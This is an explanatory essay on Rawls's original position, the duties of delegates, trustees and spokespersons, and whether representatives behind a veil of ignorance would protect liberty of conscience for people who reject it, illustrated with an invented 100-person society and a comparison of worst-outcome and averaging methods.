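# Whose values count when principles are chosen for a divided population, and how the role of the representative changes the answer

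## What is the problem of choosing principles for people who disagree about values?

Theories of justice propose principles for the institutions that people have to share, such as a constitution, courts, an economy and the legal form of the family. In social contract theories of justice, the test of a principle is whether everyone who must live under it would agree to it in suitable conditions. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant developed such theories, and the American philosopher John Rawls revived the approach in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the version Rawls came to prefer, representatives choose principles on behalf of citizens, so the theory has to specify what a representative knows about the citizen he acts for, and which of that citizen's wishes and beliefs he may advance. These details matter little when citizens want roughly the same things,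 but they matter a great deal when some citizens believe that the law should enforce their faith, or that a community has claims of its own on its members.

### Why agreement, and why representatives

Fair terms of cooperation could come from God's law, from a moral order that exists independently of anyone's choice, or from an agreement among the people who are to cooperate. Rawls (1985), in *Justice As Fairness*, considers all three and chooses agreement for a practical reason. Citizens of a modern democracy share no religion or philosophy, and a principle that rests on one group's doctrine gives the other groups no grounds they could accept. He thinks the only alternative to toleration is the autocratic use of state power.

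People would disagree about values even if everyone were honest and public-spirited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls attributes this disagreement partly to the limits of human judgment and to differences in experience, which lead reasonable people to different religious and moral convictions. He calls a person's view of what makes life worth living, including these convictions, a conception of the good. Such a conception need not be selfish. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) includes in it the desire for certain other people and associations to flourish.

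The meeting Rawls describes never took place, and an obvious objection is that an imaginary agreement binds no one. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose two people are playing poker and find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player argues that the other would surely have agreed to this if they had discussed it before the game. Dworkin thinks this argument adds nothing of substance, because if throwing the hand in is fair and sensible, the imagined agreement only draws attention to that fact. In his other example, an owner who did not know the value of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but that gives no court a reason to force the sale on Wednesday, once he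 knows what it is worth.

The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes much of this. The imagined agreement creates no new obligation, and only helps work out what follows from convictions about fairness that people presumably already hold. That seems a sound defence of the method, but it limits the method's reach, because the result gives a reason only to people who accept the conditions of choice. A citizen who thinks it impious to choose laws without considering God has no reason yet to care what the imagined parties would choose.

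In Dworkin's summary of Rawls's early theory, the choosers are ordinary men and women who are temporarily ignorant of their own tastes, talents and convictions. Rawls later preferred to describe them as representatives who act as trustees or guardians for particular citizens. He may have wanted to head off the charge that the choosers are selfish, since a trustee who gave away his beneficiary's property out of general benevolence would be neglecting his duty. A trustee follows his own judgment of what is good for the people he represents. A representative could instead be, for example, a delegate, who must follow their stated wishes, or a spokesperson, who argues from their convictions whether or not he shares them.

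Even a theory in which people "choose for themselves" relies on stand-ins, because the people in the thought experiment never exactly match the real population. In the general scheme given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, model choosers (N) choose rules (R) in a specified setting (M). Their choice gives the real population (N*) a reason to comply with the rules insofar as real people can share the reasons that moved the model choosers.

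Model choosers who closely resemble real people will disagree as real people do, because they reason from incompatible religious, secular and other views. Agreement follows easily if the theorist removes these differences, because, as Rawls observed, "each is convinced by the same arguments", but the population may then not recognise the arguments as its own. Perfectly informed choosers, for example, might have no religious beliefs and so no interest in religious freedom, while the problem arises among people who do have such beliefs. The philosopher Gerald Gaus concluded that choosers who are anything like real people could at best agree on a set of acceptable contracts, each better than no contract, which they would then rank differently.

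### The original position

Rawls's original position is an imagined meeting in which representatives of free and equal citizens choose principles for the main institutions of their society. They compare a short list of options from the history of philosophy and must all agree on one. The list includes utilitarianism, the view that institutions should satisfy people's desires or interests as much as possible, and perfectionism, which ranks institutions by some ideal of human excellence. It also includes the pair of principles that Rawls thinks the representatives would choose. The first, which takes priority, guarantees every citizen the same adequate set of basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and most benefit the least advantaged.

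The veil of ignorance is supposed to make the meeting fair. A representative does not know the class, wealth, race, gender or talents of the person he acts for, or that person's conception of the good. He also lacks particular facts about the society, including its history and religious institutions, so he cannot tell whether a given faith has many followers or few. He does know general facts from economics, psychology and the other sciences, and he knows that resources are moderately scarce and that citizens hold firm but differing convictions.

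Locke's version of the contract helps to explain why Rawls keeps the parties from knowing certain facts about themselves. Locke's contractors know everything about themselves. On Rawls's reading, women, and men without property, could rationally accept a constitution under which only propertied men vote, since they would still gain the benefits of living under a government. People in a strong position can use what they know to get favourable terms. This makes it easy to defend hiding the parties' wealth and sex from them. Hiding their convictions is more contentious, because a believer regards his faith as a truth that bears on what the laws should be, even if belonging to the dominant faith also gives him a bargaining advantage.

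A representative who doesn't know what his client wants seems to have nothing to go on. Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel, among others, objected that nobody can choose ethical principles without knowing his final ends or the values of his community. Rawls's answer is a list of primary goods, things that he assumes citizens need whatever their particular aims. Rawls gives five kinds:

- the basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience;
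- freedom of movement and free choice of occupation;
- the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility;
- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning features of institutions that normally give citizens a sense of their own worth.

The parties prefer more of these to less, and they do not envy one another's share.

Rawls drew the list of primary goods from a conception of the person that he fixed in advance. In this conception, a citizen has a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Primary goods are what people need to exercise those capacities and to pursue a wide range of ends. Rawls acknowledged that readers would recognise this conception of the person as a liberal one. He did not derive the list from what all ways of life have in common because, he wrote, a survey might find few common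 ends, and those it found might not serve the purposes of a conception of justice. His approach has odd consequences for some citizens. If a man believes that revising his faith would be apostasy, his representative, who knows nothing of the belief, will still try to protect his power to revise it.

Utilitarians have used a thinner veil. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, a single chooser knows everybody's desires and circumstances and is ignorant only of which person he is, so he picks whatever satisfies desires best on average. Both veils are impartial, but the thin one counts a preference that grew out of racial segregation like any other, which Rawls's defenders regard as a decisive fault. The thick veil excludes that preference, along with everybody else's particular desires and convictions.

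### Illiberal and non-individualist views

An illiberal view is a moral view that approves of restricting basic liberties for the sake of a faith, a custom or an order. The term describes what the view permits, not the sincerity or intelligence of the people who hold it.

Catholic integralism is a contemporary example, which its supporters at The Josias set out in *Integralism in Three Sentences* (2016). They argue, roughly, that politics cannot set aside the question of what human life is for, because government's task is to direct people to their final goal. In their view, people have one goal in this life and another that is eternal, and a separate power rules them with regard to each. Since the eternal goal is higher, they conclude that the temporal power must submit to the spiritual.

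Those three sentences don't mention coercion. The connection with liberty comes from elsewhere in the tradition. According to *The Integralist Mirroring of Liberal Ideals*, a critical article in Church Life Journal, integralists want to retrieve the ideal of a confessional state and the Church's juridical and even coercive authority. The critic calls them a "small cadre", so their views should not be taken to represent Catholic opinion in general. Integralists would also deny that they are sacrificing anyone's good, because they think a government serves people's good better by helping them towards salvation than by leaving the matter alone.

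A non-individualist view is a moral view on which a family, community or tradition has claims that do not reduce to those of its members. The southern African ethic of ubuntu, in its more communitarian forms, is a living example. Its adherents sum it up in the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. They might explain that a child becomes a person only through kin and community, including the dead, and owes it to them to keep the community in harmony and hand it on. They might add that asking what he would have chosen apart from them is asking about somebody who never existed. Adherents disagree about how far a community may press such claims against one of its members.

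Rawls describes citizens' relation to their society differently. He calls them "self-originating sources of valid claims", meaning that their claims have weight even when they don't derive from duties owed to society. He contrasts this with a conception on which a person's claims count only if they follow from such duties or from an ascribed role. The two conceptions differ less than this suggests, because Rawls also treats as self-originating the claims that citizens base on duties within their own moral doctrine. An adherent of ubuntu can therefore put forward a duty to his kin, but it counts as his own claim, because the community has none of its own to put forward.

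Rawls himself once rejected social contract liberalism. Gregory's *Before the Original Position* examines Rawls's 1942 undergraduate thesis, which interpreted sin and faith through the concept of community. His reasons for rejecting social contract liberalism in the thesis anticipate many of the objections critics later made to him.

Illiberal and non-individualist views overlap, but they are not the same. Someone who would ban a heresy purely to save individual souls is illiberal but still an individualist. A clan that claims lifelong loyalty from its members has a non-individualist view, but if it refuses to use force or law to get that loyalty, it leaves every basic liberty in place. Illiberal views are the harder problem for Rawls, because liberalism as he states it accepts many conceptions of the good only if they respect the limits set by principles of justice. People with illiberal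 views dispute those limits, which are what the representatives have met to choose.

### Admission, voice and combination

People who argue about whose values should count are often arguing about different things. They may disagree about whether a given conviction or wish should count at all. They may disagree about whether people should speak for themselves or through a representative, and how far a representative may depart from what they say they want. Or they may disagree about how to combine values, since unanimous agreement, a majority vote and a sum of satisfactions can produce different decisions from the same values.

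In a referendum, voters speak for themselves, can act on almost any motive, and decide by majority. Harsanyi's chooser takes into account an equally wide range of motives, but decides on everyone's behalf, by averaging. Rawls's parties set aside all particular convictions and reason from interests they attribute to every citizen. They act as trustees for the citizens and must agree unanimously, which is easy when they all have the same information and reason in the same way.

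Confusing these matters leads to remedies that don't address the complaint. Suppose believers complain that Rawls's procedure excludes their values, and the organisers respond by appointing fellow believers as their representatives. This changes who speaks for them but still excludes their values, because as long as the veil stays in place, the new representatives do not know whose faith they share and cannot argue from it.

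Baum (2020) draws a similar division in discussing proposals for AI systems that act on society's aggregate views. He argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view, so the designers must decide on standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify them) and aggregation (how to combine them). But measurement is narrower than voice, because an accurate survey of a congregation's beliefs would not settle whether anyone should argue for them, or in what terms.

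### A society of 100 people

An invented society of 100 people makes it easier to compare answers. Sixty belong to a devout community, 30 are individualists, who think people should decide for themselves how to live, and 10 belong to a minority faith. Within the devout community, 48 people support its rules and 12 are internal dissenters, members who reject the values their group's representative puts forward.

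Two rules are in dispute. The internal rule penalises only members who leave the devout community. The general rule imposes the community's public observance on everyone. An example could be a compulsory day of rest.

| Group | People | Could face the penalty for leaving | Position on the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout, supporting the community's rules | 48 | Yes | Support |
| Devout, dissenting | 12 | Yes | Oppose |
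| Individualists | 30 | No | Oppose |
| Minority faith | 10 | No | Oppose |

The 48 are four-fifths of their own community but just under half of the society, so the general rule has 48 supporters and 52 opponents.

To an outsider, the 48's support for the general rule looks like an external preference, a preference about how other people live, but the 48 may see it differently. In *The original position*, a set of 2013 course notes from Pomona College, Michael Green compared two losses. An intolerant majority might prevent a member of a religious minority from practising his religion as God commands, or liberal principles of justice might prevent a member of a religious majority from practising his. Green did not see how representatives could know which loss is worse unless someone had already told them what the people they represent value most. The 48 are not a majority of the whole society,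 but if their faith requires everybody to keep an observance, they can say that defeating the general rule prevents them from practising their religion as God commands, just as the 10 would say if it were adopted.

The internal rule doesn't apply to outsiders, so it can look like the community's own business. A supporter could defend it on non-individualist grounds, arguing that the community raised its members and has a claim on them that leaving would violate. The rule burdens anyone who wants to leave, and those people are most likely to be among the 12. The example doesn't specify how heavy the penalty is or how strongly anyone feels about either rule.

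## What is a representative supposed to represent: wishes, interests or convictions?

Suppose a devout shopkeeper tells his representative to vote against a compulsory day of rest because he would lose a day's takings. His faith, which he has never doubted, commands the day of rest. A delegate would vote against the rule because the shopkeeper asked for that. A spokesperson would argue for it because the shopkeeper's convictions support it. A trustee would have to decide whether the rule is good for the shopkeeper, and could hardly do so without some view of how to weigh his takings against his piety.

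On many issues the three approaches lead to the same vote. The choice between them matters when wishes, interests and convictions come apart.

### Burke's case against instructions

The classic case for the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave on 3 November 1774, just after winning a seat in Parliament. The city's other member had told voters that their instructions ought to bind him. Burke conceded that voters' wishes should have "great weight" with a representative, who must always put their interest before his own. But he refused to give up his judgment to them, which he thought would be a betrayal.

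One of Burke's arguments is that making laws requires reasoning, and a binding instruction settles the conclusion before the discussion begins. The people deciding may then be three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. He accepted that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should certainly prevail. His other main argument is that Parliament is the assembly of one nation with one interest, not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests". He concluded that the member for Bristol should not promote a local interest plainly opposed to the good of everyone else.

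The argument about deliberation is strong when voters might be wrong about facts, such as what a tax would do to trade. It is weaker when their instruction follows from a religious duty, because they may not expect a debate in the capital to reveal anything relevant to it. The argument about the national interest depends on a shared interest, which a divided society may lack. If 48 people think that everyone must keep a holy day and 52 disagree, their assembly may be closer to a congress of ambassadors than to the assembly of one nation that Burke described.

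The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967) explains in *The Concept of Representation* that when Burke spoke of interests, he meant a few broad and fairly fixed ones, mostly economic, which exist apart from the individuals they affect. He spoke of an agricultural interest, not of the interests of particular farmers. This is partly why he was confident that he could identify other people's interests. Birmingham elected nobody to Parliament, but Burke thought it had "virtual" representation because Bristol's members represented the trading interest, which Birmingham shared. Someone who thinks this way can work out what a city needs by studying how it makes its living, but can't work out its convictions that way, since two trading cities might hold opposing faiths.

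Bristol's voters could remove Burke even though they could not instruct him. According to an editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he went against their wishes on several issues, and by 1780 they were so discontented that he clearly could not win again. He withdrew from the poll and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The editor thinks Burke was probably right on the issues.

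### Acting for others

Pitkin's own analysis starts from the idea that to represent is to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four views of representation that she distinguished:

- The formalistic view concerns how a representative gets his position and who can call him to account.
- The descriptive view concerns how closely he resembles the people he represents.
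- The symbolic view concerns what he means to them, and whether they accept him as standing for them.
- The substantive view concerns what he does on their behalf.

The same representative can do well on one view and badly on another. A lifelong member of the devout community might win its election, resemble its members in every way and enjoy their affection, yet still vote for things that harm them. On the substantive view, that representative would have failed to act for them.

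Delegates and trustees both claim to act for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists who judge representatives by whether they serve people's best interests disagree about what those interests are. Some identify them with expressed preferences, while others apply an objective standard. Pitkin looked for a position in between. She held that a representative should use his own judgment in the interest of the represented, but should not be persistently at odds with their wishes unless he can give a good reason based on their interest.

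That seems a sensible rule for roads and taxes, but it is harder to apply to convictions. A trustee who voted against the day of rest could tell devout voters that it would have taken away their freedom to change their minds. They might reply that they see no good in that freedom. His reason would then appeal to an interest that they don't recognise as theirs.

The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the contrast between delegates and trustees conflates three separate choices. Representatives choose an aim, either the good of the whole society or that of the part they represent. They choose a source of judgment, either themselves or their constituents. And they may be more or less responsive to sanctions, such as the threat of losing an election. Treating each as a choice between two options gives eight types of representative. Burke aimed at the good of the whole, relied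 on his own judgment and did not yield to sanctions. The conventional delegate is his opposite in all three respects. But a member could also use his own judgment to get as much as possible for Bristol alone, or ask the voters of Bristol what would be best for the nation and vote accordingly.

Burke's argument about deliberation concerns whose judgment a representative should follow, while his argument about the national interest concerns whose good the representative should pursue. These are separate choices, so one can accept either argument without the other.

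A spokesperson doesn't fit neatly into Rehfeld's scheme, because he takes his premises from the people he represents but uses his own judgment about what follows from them. He need not share those premises, and his reasoning can lead him to oppose what the shopkeeper asked for. Whether he may also sign restrictions that he would reject for himself is a separate question.

### Representatives whom nobody elected

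Many people who speak for a group hold no office. In *Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024) calls them informal political representatives. She defines them as people whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on matters suited to broad public discussion, although no systematic election or selection procedure gave them that role. For example, someone might make a personal complaint at a city council meeting, and the council members might treat it as the complaint of the whole neighbourhood. They have then made that person the neighbourhood's representative, perhaps without the person knowing.

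The main historical example in Salkin's *Democracy within, justice without* (2021) is Booker T. Washington, who addressed Black and white southerners at an exposition in Atlanta in 1895. The governor of Georgia introduced him as a representative of Black Americans, and two presidents later sought his advice on race relations. Even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his most persistent critics, called him the recognised spokesman of ten million people. Washington said he was conveying the sentiments of the masses of his race, but on Salkin's account nobody can appoint himself a representative, and Washington's audiences made him one. In Rehfeld's general theory of representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, whether someone is a representative likewise depends on whether a relevant audience accepts them as one.

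An informal representative could act as a delegate, a trustee or a spokesperson. Salkin argues that those who represent oppressed or marginalised groups have two sets of duties. The duties of "democracy within" are to consult the group's members, welcome criticism, be open about what they are doing, and train possible replacements so that the group does not depend on them. The duties of "justice without" require them to use their position to reduce the group's oppression. Du Bois's complaints against Washington were of both kinds. He objected that Washington suppressed dissent, and that he offered white southerners friendly relations even if they did not recognise Black southerners' civil and political rights.

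The two sets of duties can conflict. During the Montgomery bus boycott, on 8 December 1955, Martin Luther King and other organisers met privately with city officials and the bus company. Salkin imagines that they had reached a good provisional deal on seating but that the city wanted an answer immediately. King would then have had to choose between taking the deal back to the riders, which would almost certainly have lost it, and committing about 40,000 Black riders to it without asking them.

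Salkin thinks that a representative's duties towards the group, including the duty to consult it, normally come before ending oppression, though some people would reverse that order. Her reason is that a representative should not risk becoming another oppressor of people who are already at his mercy. She allows exceptions. King had more discretion than most because the community had in effect authorised him when almost all riders joined the boycott, well above the 60 per cent the organisers had hoped for. A representative may also have more freedom if the group has other ways to make itself heard or, in rare cases, if people are in immediate danger.

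Salkin's representatives are not delegates, because they have a duty to consult people but not to obey them. They are not quite spokespersons either, because their duty to the cause comes from a general moral principle about oppression, not from the group's beliefs. If a persecuted sect wanted the power to punish members for leaving, it is hard to see how "justice without" could require its representative to ask for that power.

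### What kind of representative is a Rawlsian party?

Rawls instructs the parties in the original position to do the best they can for the citizens they represent, but the parties never learn what those citizens want or believe. They therefore can't be delegates for the citizens' wishes or full spokespersons for their convictions. A party is like a lawyer who knows that his client has a conscientious objection but not what the client objects to. The lawyer can insist that such convictions are not open to bargaining, but he can't base an argument on their content.

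Rawls later called the parties trustees, and that label fits best, although they differ considerably from Burke's trustee. Burke's representative follows his conscience and puts the nation before his city. A Rawlsian party considers only the good of the citizen he represents, and no prior principle of justice guides him. Even the citizen's sense of justice matters to him only as a means to that citizen's good, for instance because a stable and just society helps people carry out their plans. The fairness comes from conditions such as the veil, which Rawls says are "simply imposed from without". On Rehfeld's three choices, a party aims at the good of one citizen, relies on his own judgment and faces no sanctions, since the citizen can't dismiss him.

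A trustee still has to know what is good for the person he represents. Rawls's answer runs roughly as follows:

1. The party must advance the citizen's good as the citizen's own conception of the good defines it.
2. The veil hides the content of that conception. The party knows only that the citizen has one, and what such conceptions generally contain.
3. The party therefore seems unable to make a rational agreement for him.
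4. "To solve this problem", as Rawls puts it, the theory supplies the list of primary goods, which people need both to pursue their ends and to exercise the two capacities in Rawls's conception of the person.

In the fourth step, an assumed idea of the citizen's interests replaces his missing convictions. One part of the test for primary goods stays close to the original task, since it concerns what people need to pursue their ends, whatever those may be. The part about the capacities goes further and attributes to every citizen an interest in being able to form and revise a conception of the good, even if his own conception gives him no such interest.

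Rawls argues that nobody has a guarantee that his present way of life is the most rational one for him, so the ability to revise it is a means to his good. He accepts that many people take their beliefs on faith or from custom, and says they should not be criticised for it.

Any trustee who lacks information has to make assumptions, but an ordinary trustee would try to find out more. Salkin advises people who speak for prisoners, or for people who have disappeared, to consult relatives, lawyers or others who have been in the same situation. A Rawlsian party may not do this, because the answers would reveal what the veil is supposed to hide. Because the party's ignorance is deliberate, Rawls cannot defend the assumed interests merely by pointing out that the party has nothing else to go on. He also has to show that keeping the party ignorant is fair.

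### How the devout community's representative would vote

If each group in the society of 100 sends one representative, whose vote counts once for every member of the group, the devout community's representative has 60 of the 100 votes. He alone can then decide both the internal rule, which penalises leaving, and the general rule, which imposes the observance on everyone.

If he is a delegate, he has to turn 60 instructions into one vote. He follows the majority of his members and votes for both rules. The general rule passes by 60 to 40, although only 48 people in the society want it. If he could split his votes to match his instructions, it would fail by 48 to 52. Salkin might call the undivided vote "homogenizing", since it could lead others to think that the 12 dissenters agree with the 48.

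A trustee who judges by primary goods votes against both rules. The internal rule makes it harder for any of the 60 to act on a change of mind. The general rule restricts the liberty of conscience of all 60, even the 48 who would keep the observance anyway. But a trustee follows his own judgment of what is good for people, which may differ from Rawls's. If he believes that the community's faith is true and that both rules help its members towards salvation, he votes for both.

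The spokesperson's vote depends on what the faith teaches, which the example doesn't specify. If it teaches that God requires the whole society to keep the observance, he argues and votes for the general rule. If it teaches that an observance is worthless unless people keep it willingly, he has to oppose the general rule, even though 48 of his members want it. He might still support the internal rule if the faith also teaches that members owe something to the community that raised them.

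| Representative | Internal rule | General rule | What could change his vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate following the majority | For | For | A new majority among the 60 |
| Trustee judging by primary goods | Against | Against | A different view of what people need |
| Trustee who believes the faith | For | For | A loss of faith on his own part |
| Spokesperson, if the faith requires observance by all | For | For | A different understanding of the faith |
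| Spokesperson, if only willing observance counts but members owe the community a debt | For | Against | A different understanding of the faith |

Now suppose 20 of the 48 turn against the general rule. The delegate has 28 members for it and 32 against, so he switches his vote. The trustee who believes the faith still votes for the rule, because he thinks it is good for the members whether they want it or not. The spokesperson has to find out why the 20 changed their minds. If they have come to understand their faith differently, he may have to argue from different premises. If they are only tired of losing a day's takings, his argument stays the same.

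## Would representatives behind a veil of ignorance protect liberty even for people who reject it?

A party in the original position might be acting for one of the 48 people who want the general rule, and he cannot find out whether he is. Rawls thinks the party would still insist on equal liberty of conscience, even though this would stop the 48 from imposing their observance on everyone. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* gives three grounds for this conclusion. One starts from the convictions people already hold, and the other two start from their ability to examine and change those convictions.

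### Three grounds for liberty of conscience

Rawls argues from citizens' existing convictions that the parties should not gamble with liberty of conscience. He assumes that citizens already hold firm religious, philosophical or moral views. A party doesn't know whether his client's view is widespread or rare. The party could accept a principle that gives minority religions less freedom, hoping that his client belongs to the dominant religion and would gain from it. But if the client belonged to a minority, the client would suffer for the party's bet. Rawls thinks a party who gambled this way would show that he did not know what a religious or moral conviction was. He concludes that if only one of the available principles guarantees equal liberty of conscience, and it is workable, the parties have to adopt it.

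Gambling is often reasonable, and a trustee may put some of his client's savings into shares. But Rawls thinks convictions differ from savings because people treat them as non-negotiable. He accepts that people convert and change their minds, but presumes that they do so out of conviction and reflection, not for wealth or status. Even if that presumption is often false, he thinks the representative still has a duty to protect the client's conception of the good.

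Rawls adds that this ground only draws attention to the position of someone who has to protect a conviction without knowing its content, and that it is, strictly speaking, "not an argument". If a critic replies that all human interests can be traded against each other at some rate, so that enough money could make up for some loss of religious freedom, Rawls thinks the discussion has reached an impasse. One way to continue is to try to show that the basic liberties belong to a workable conception of justice that fits the deepest convictions of a democratic society.

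The second ground treats liberty as a means. It rests on Rawls's point that anyone may have reason to revise his way of life, which people can do only if they are free to make mistakes. Rawls thinks they also need freedom of association, because liberty of conscience is useless if like-minded citizens may not join together.

The third ground concerns people who want to have true beliefs and good aims and also to understand why they are true and good. Through this understanding, they want to make their conception of the good their own, an idea Rawls takes from John Stuart Mill. Their conception need not be original. Someone can grow up in a religious tradition, examine it as an adult and find that it meets the standards of his own reason. For him, this reasoning is part of a good life as well as a way of finding one. The parties protect liberty of conscience partly to keep such a life possible.

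A man who regards revising his faith as apostasy has little use for the freedom to revise it, and if he accepts his faith on authority, he may not care whether he reasoned his way to it. He might also notice that the parties guarantee him the chance to live an examined life but not the chance to live in a society that publicly honours God. Of the three grounds, only the case against gambling starts from convictions like his as he holds them. So whether the parties can justify liberty to people who reject it depends largely on whether that case succeeds.

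### Democratic theocracy

In his course notes, Green tests the original position by having the parties compare principles in pairs and choose the one with the less bad worst outcome. He thinks this is a good argument against utilitarianism. At worst, a person under Rawls's principles gets less satisfaction than he might have had, while a person under utilitarianism suffers religious persecution. It would make no sense to risk persecution for some extra satisfaction.

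Green then replaces utilitarianism with "democratic theocracy", a principle that allows the majority to establish a theocracy. The parties must now compare the two religious losses he did not know how to rank, the persecuted minority's under theocracy and the frustrated majority's under Rawls's principles.

Green acknowledged that Rawls used the original position to compare his theory with utilitarianism, not to handle cases like this. But the example is a fair test of the argument against gambling. Rawls says that people will not trade their convictions for wealth or office, which doesn't help when either choice may sacrifice the client's convictions. The party gambles whichever principle he chooses, because his client may face persecution under democratic theocracy, and under equal liberty the client may have to live in a society he believes disobeys God.

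In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considers a believer who says that divine law is absolute and permits no agreement with people of other faiths. Without trying to refute him, Rawls answers that if people of different faiths can agree on any principle, it has to be equal liberty, because nobody can expect others to accept an inferior liberty. This gives the parties a good reason to reject a principle that names one faith as the official one. But democratic theocracy names no faith and lets any faith rule if it wins a majority, so the parties cannot reject it on that ground.

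### Comparing the two losses

If the society adopts the general rule, the people who do worst are those it burdens, who each lose p. If it does not, the people who do worst are the rule's frustrated supporters, who each lose f. A party who compares worst outcomes therefore favours liberty if p is greater than f, whatever the supporters' share of the population.

Harsanyi's chooser instead assumes that he has an equal chance of being anyone, and picks the option with the best average. De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024), in *Original position arguments*, set out both methods formally. In one of their examples, one option gives a person either 1 or 2 units of welfare and another gives him either 6 or 0, depending on circumstances he knows nothing about. A chooser who compares worst outcomes picks the first option, whose worst is 1 rather than 0, while one who averages picks the second, whose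 average is 3 rather than 1.5.

With the general rule, the average loss is (1 − m)p, because only the people who are not supporters bear the burden. Without the rule, the average loss is mf. Averaging therefore favours liberty if

p/f > m/(1 − m).

| Supporters' share (m) | Averaging favours liberty if p is more than |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | about 0.92 times f |
| 0.60 | 1.5 times f |
| 0.75 | 3 times f |
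| 0.90 | 9 times f |

In the society of 100, averaging can favour liberty even if each burdened person loses slightly less than each frustrated supporter, because there are more burdened people. If 90 of the 100 supported the rule, averaging would favour liberty only if each of the other 10 lost more than nine times as much as a frustrated supporter. If each lost 5 units and each frustrated supporter lost 1, the losses would total 50 under the rule and 90 under liberty, so averaging would favour the rule. Comparing worst outcomes would favour liberty, because the largest individual loss would be 5 units under the rule and 1 under liberty.

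The method this seems to favour, comparing worst outcomes, ignores how many people suffer each loss. If f were slightly greater than p, it would favour imposing the observance on 99 people to spare one supporter. It protects liberty only if persecution is the greater loss.

Losses also differ among the 52 people whom the rule burdens. Suppose the compulsory day of rest conflicts with the minority faith, so that each of its 10 members loses 5, while each of the other 42 loses 0.5. If each supporter would lose 2 without the rule, the total loss is 71 with the rule and 96 without it, so averaging favours the rule. A party who compares worst outcomes would reject it, because each of the 10 would lose more under the rule than anyone would lose without it.

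Green's principle lets only a majority impose its religion. When a majority does so, m is above one half, so m/(1 − m) is above 1 and averaging always requires a stronger case for liberty than comparing worst outcomes does. The 48 are not a majority, so the principle would not help them unless the devout community voted as a bloc.

### Where the numbers come from

Both methods need p and f, and the veil does not supply them. De Coninck and Van De Putte's model takes each person's level of welfare in each outcome as given. They assume that these levels can be compared between people, and averaging also requires the sizes of the differences to be meaningful. The veil only hides from the chooser which person he is, so he needs some other way to judge how bad it is for a believer to live under a law that ignores God's commands.

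In such a model, the chooser also has only these numbers to base a decision on. De Coninck and Van De Putte prove that original position arguments of this kind can support a rule for social choice only if the rule ignores who gets what and in which circumstances. Suppose there are two people and two possible states of the world. One policy gives the first person 0 and the second person 1 in both states. Another gives 1 to a different person in each state and 0 to the other. A third gives both people 0 in one state and 1 in the other. Any rule that such an argument can support must treat the three policies as equally acceptable, even though the first person may care a good deal that the first policy always leaves him worse off.

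De Coninck and Van De Putte think a richer model could avoid this result by separating uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about who one is. Even then, someone would have to say how bad persecution is compared with frustration.

Harsanyi's chooser knows everybody's desires, so he could look the numbers up. He would base f on how strongly the actual supporters feel, so a more fervent community would count for more. Rawls's parties know neither the convictions nor the supporters' share, so they measure losses in primary goods. A burdened person loses part of a basic liberty, while a frustrated supporter loses almost nothing, because primary goods do not include the power to make other people keep an observance. This puts f close to zero, and both methods then favour liberty even when m is 0.9. But critics who think primary goods are biased against communal values will not accept this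 measure as neutral.

A better argument that p is greater than f starts from what believers themselves care about. Take a man whose faith requires everyone to keep a holy day. Under equal liberty, he can keep the day himself, worship with others and try to persuade the rest of society. Under a rival faith's theocracy, he might lose all these freedoms, and society would still not keep the right day. He would have everything he regrets about the liberal society and suffer persecution as well. This applies even to the most fervent client a party could have, so a party who compares worst outcomes should choose liberty. The argument does not assume that the client might ever want to change his mind. Democratic theocracy wouldn't give this man what he wants either, since he wants the true faith to rule whether or not it is the most popular.

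This argument doesn't work for every believer. Some might hold that an observance is worthless unless the whole society keeps it. Equal liberty could deprive them of nearly as much as a rival theocracy would. Others might prefer a state that honours the wrong god to one that honours none. The argument also shows only that p is greater than f, not by how much, so a chooser who averages could still side with a large majority.

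Beliefs about salvation make the calculation even harder. In a handout for another class, *Public Reason* at Pomona College, Green quotes Rawls on the clash between religions that seek converts to save their souls. Rawls thought this clash had introduced into people's conceptions of the good "a transcendent element not admitting of compromise", which left them to choose between equal liberty of conscience and a mortal conflict that only circumstance and exhaustion could moderate.

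A frustrated supporter who thinks that souls are lost because the law tolerates error may regard f as greater than any earthly loss, and a persecuted believer may think the same about p. If both losses are infinite, neither method gives an answer. The threat of mortal conflict is a practical reason to choose liberty, but a weaker one for a group that expects to win. In the accompanying notes, *Public reason* (Pomona College), Green concludes that Rawls has probably solved a "shallow" version of the problem of religious belief but not the "deep" one, in which salvation is at issue.

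### Citizens as free and equal

Rawls settles the comparison through his conception of citizens as free and equal persons. They are equal because they all have, to the necessary minimum degree, the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Rawls holds that having both capacities to this degree is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice, so differences in talent above the minimum do not affect a person's standing as a citizen.

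This conception has its roots in Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*, Rawls understood Kant to mean that people act autonomously when they choose principles that express their nature as free and equal rational beings. Rawls thought Kant had not shown how moral principles express that nature, and he offered the original position to show it. The veil hides everything particular about a citizen, leaving chiefly an interest in the two capacities. It therefore both prevents unfair bargaining and reflects a view about which facts about a person matter most.

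In Green's discussion of democratic theocracy, Rawls tells the parties that they represent people who value forming their own views and want to be able to revise them. Being locked into one religion is terrible for such people, so the parties would probably conclude that a persecuted member of a minority is worse off than a frustrated member of a majority.

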